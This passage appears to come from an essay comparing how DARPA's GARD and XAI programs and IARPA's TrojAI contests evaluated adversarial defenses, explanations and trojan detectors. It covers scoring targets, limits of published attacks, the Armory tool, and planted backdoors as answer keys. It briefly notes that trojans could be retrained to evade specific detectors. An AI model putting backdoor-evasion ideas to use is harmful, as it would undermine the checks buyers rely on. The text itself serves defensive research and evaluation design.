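The first score, the defense figure of merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The second, the defense improvement over baseline defense, compares that recovery with what the existing defense achieves. DARPA set the same DFOM targets for images, sound and video, but after the first phase it set much higher DIBD targets for sound and video:

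| Score to exceed | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, all inputs | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| DIBD, images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| DIBD, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a model is 90% accurate normally and 10% accurate under attack. The existing defense raises accuracy under attack to 50%, and a new one raises it to 74%. The new defense's DFOM is 64/80, or 0.8, which exceeds the Phase 2 target for images. Its DIBD is 64/40, or 1.6, which misses the target of more than 2. Even a defense that restored the full 90% would miss that target, because its DIBD would be 80/40, or exactly 2.

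DIBD equals the new defense's DFOM divided by the old one's. A defense that recovers all the lost accuracy has a DFOM of 1, so DIBD can exceed 100 only if the existing defense recovers less than 1% of it. The Phase 3 targets for sound and video were therefore achievable only if existing defenses were nearly useless. If one of them worked even modestly well, teams would fail no matter how good their own defenses were. TrojAI's pass mark was cruder, but a team could always reach it in principle because it depended only on the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

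Besides these two numbers, DARPA wanted evaluators to consider computing time, energy use and how much the attacker had to know, and it wanted at least one test per phase in the physical world. The evaluator might weight these factors differently in each scenario. GARD aimed to find out which defense worked best in a particular situation, which is more useful to an engineer than one overall ranking but doesn't produce a leaderboard.

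GARD also had trouble with its attacks that TrojAI avoided. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks an enemy could use, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{pub}}$ the published ones, and $\text{Acc}(a)$ the defended model's accuracy under attack $a$. Then

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{Acc}(a) \;\leq\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{pub}}} \text{Acc}(a)$$

The left side is what a user needs to know, and the right side is the most that GARD could measure, since DARPA relied on published attacks and barred teams from developing new ones. The gap can be large because the best attack on a defense is usually one designed for it. An evaluator can give every team the same attacks, which makes the comparison fair but may make the defenses look stronger than they are. The evaluator can instead tailor the attacks to each defense, but then each team takes a different test.

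TrojAI tested every detector on the same models, and NIST determined which models contained trojans before any detector ran. This made the detectors easy to rank, but partly because nobody was retraining the trojans to evade particular detectors. If attackers had adapted in this way, TrojAI would have had the same evaluation problem as GARD.

### Software or models

GARD left behind tools rather than competition results. DARPA (2021) lists a testbed for defenses among the program's core objectives, and the result was Armory, software that runs attacks on a defended model and measures the effect. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD by then, said in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* that Armory was for people who test AI systems, including systems their organization had bought, and that a second package, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, was for the developers who build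 them. DARPA's *GARD* page also offers APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and training materials from Google.

Draper's tester sounds a lot like TrojAI's buyer, but Armory shows how a model responds to the attacks the tester runs, so it won't reveal a trojan unless the tester already has the trigger or a way to find it.

Anyone could use GARD's tools, and Draper wanted outsiders to contribute. He told MeriTalk that cryptography had improved by "letting people take a run at things". He also expected defenses to need constant replacement, and told the Open Source Initiative that none would be "perfect forever". The tools would let a new defense spread quickly once someone found it.

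Tools like Armory only work if somebody maintains them. According to the repository index Ecosyste.ms, the original Armory is now only for teams in the GARD program and was last updated more than two years ago. Its developers direct everyone else to a rewritten version, armory-library. TrojAI's models don't need maintenance in the same way, and a researcher can still download the 2020 traffic-sign classifiers and run a detector on them. But while Armory users can supply a new model, TrojAI's models go out of date, and a detector that works on all of them may be useless on a current language model.

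### What the known labels allowed

The case for TrojAI's format is that evaluators could plant the trojans themselves. NIST trained the models, so it knew which ones contained trojans and could make more when needed. It could score detectors automatically, keep the answers secret and let outside teams enter. Everyone could see when a method failed, as the linear weight classifier did in Round 13. In XAI, by contrast, a team whose explanations didn't help users could reasonably have blamed the task, the interface or the choice of users.

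Naming a threat, as "trojan" does and "explainable" doesn't, evidently isn't enough to give a program a daily public ranking. DARPA also named a threat in GARD and described an arms race, but the program had no such ranking because a defense's score depended on the attack, the scenario and the resources available.

However, GARD doesn't show that the name is irrelevant. It also had known answers for the images, though not for the defenses, and DARPA could have built a public leaderboard around a fixed set of attacks. GARD is therefore an intermediate case, and a program with a full answer key and no threat would be a cleaner test.

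### Contests that DARPA paid for

DARPA has funded such programs since at least the late 1980s, when NIST was running speech-recognition tests for the agency. Systems transcribed recordings, and NIST counted the errors against a correct transcript. XAI's planners knew about such contests, since the solicitation names NIST as a possible source of test problems.

This shows that DARPA, like IARPA, understands contests. DARPA used a ranked test when a computer could check the answer, and user experiments when it couldn't. The speech tests also support the argument about known labels, because they had much the same format as TrojAI even though their name didn't refer to a threat.

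A second objection is that three programs are a small sample, and nobody picked them at random. XAI makes a convenient contrast because explanation is hard to measure. The programs also differed in size and age. DARPA expected each XAI team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year, so 11 teams would have cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year. IARPA originally planned TrojAI as a much smaller effort. Three cases aren't enough to separate the effect of known labels from the effects of money, managers or timing.

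TrojAI's own results also varied with whether the right answers were known, even though the agency and the threat stayed the same. Evaluators produced rankings when they had labels, but studying natural triggers in clean models gave them only a list of candidates that needed more analysis. When teams scanned public repositories, where nobody knew the right answers, Reese and colleagues could report only that they hadn't identified coordinated attacks. It also seems unlikely that XAI simply hired people who weren't suited to contests, since SRI, Boston University and the University of California San Diego had researchers in both programs.

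The sample can't show whether ranking teams led to better research. That would require knowing how far trojan detection would have progressed with the same money and no leaderboard, or what XAI's teams would have built if DARPA had ranked them on an automatic score. With such a ranking, the XAI teams might well have learned to produce explanations that scored well without helping anyone.

### The question that can be scored

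That possibility leads to the most serious objection, that a problem with known answers may be narrower than the problem people need to solve. TrojAI tested whether detectors could tell if NIST had tampered with a model. A buyer wants to know whether the model is safe to use, and a clean model is still unsafe if it has a dangerous natural trigger. XAI's experiments were slow and hard to compare, but they tested whether explanations helped people do a task.

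Even a narrow test is good at exposing failure, and NIST widened the TrojAI contests in later rounds. The contests were therefore useful, but a high score is evidence only that a detector worked on the kinds of faults tested. Even the later rounds covered only faults that NIST could plant and check.

Planted faults could be used more widely than either program used them, though. An explanation can be checked when someone knows why the model behaves as it does, and whoever plants a trojan knows why the model responds to the trigger. The organizers of the 2024 competition that FEUD entered had planted the triggers, so they could mark people's answers. An XAI evaluator could test any explanation method in the same way, by training a model to rely on a known shortcut and seeing whether users notice it. This would test only whether the explanation reveals that one shortcut, but every team could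 take the same test.

The reverse experiment would suit TrojAI. An evaluator could ask software buyers to choose among NIST's models, give half the buyers a detector's report, and count how many trojaned models each group accepted.
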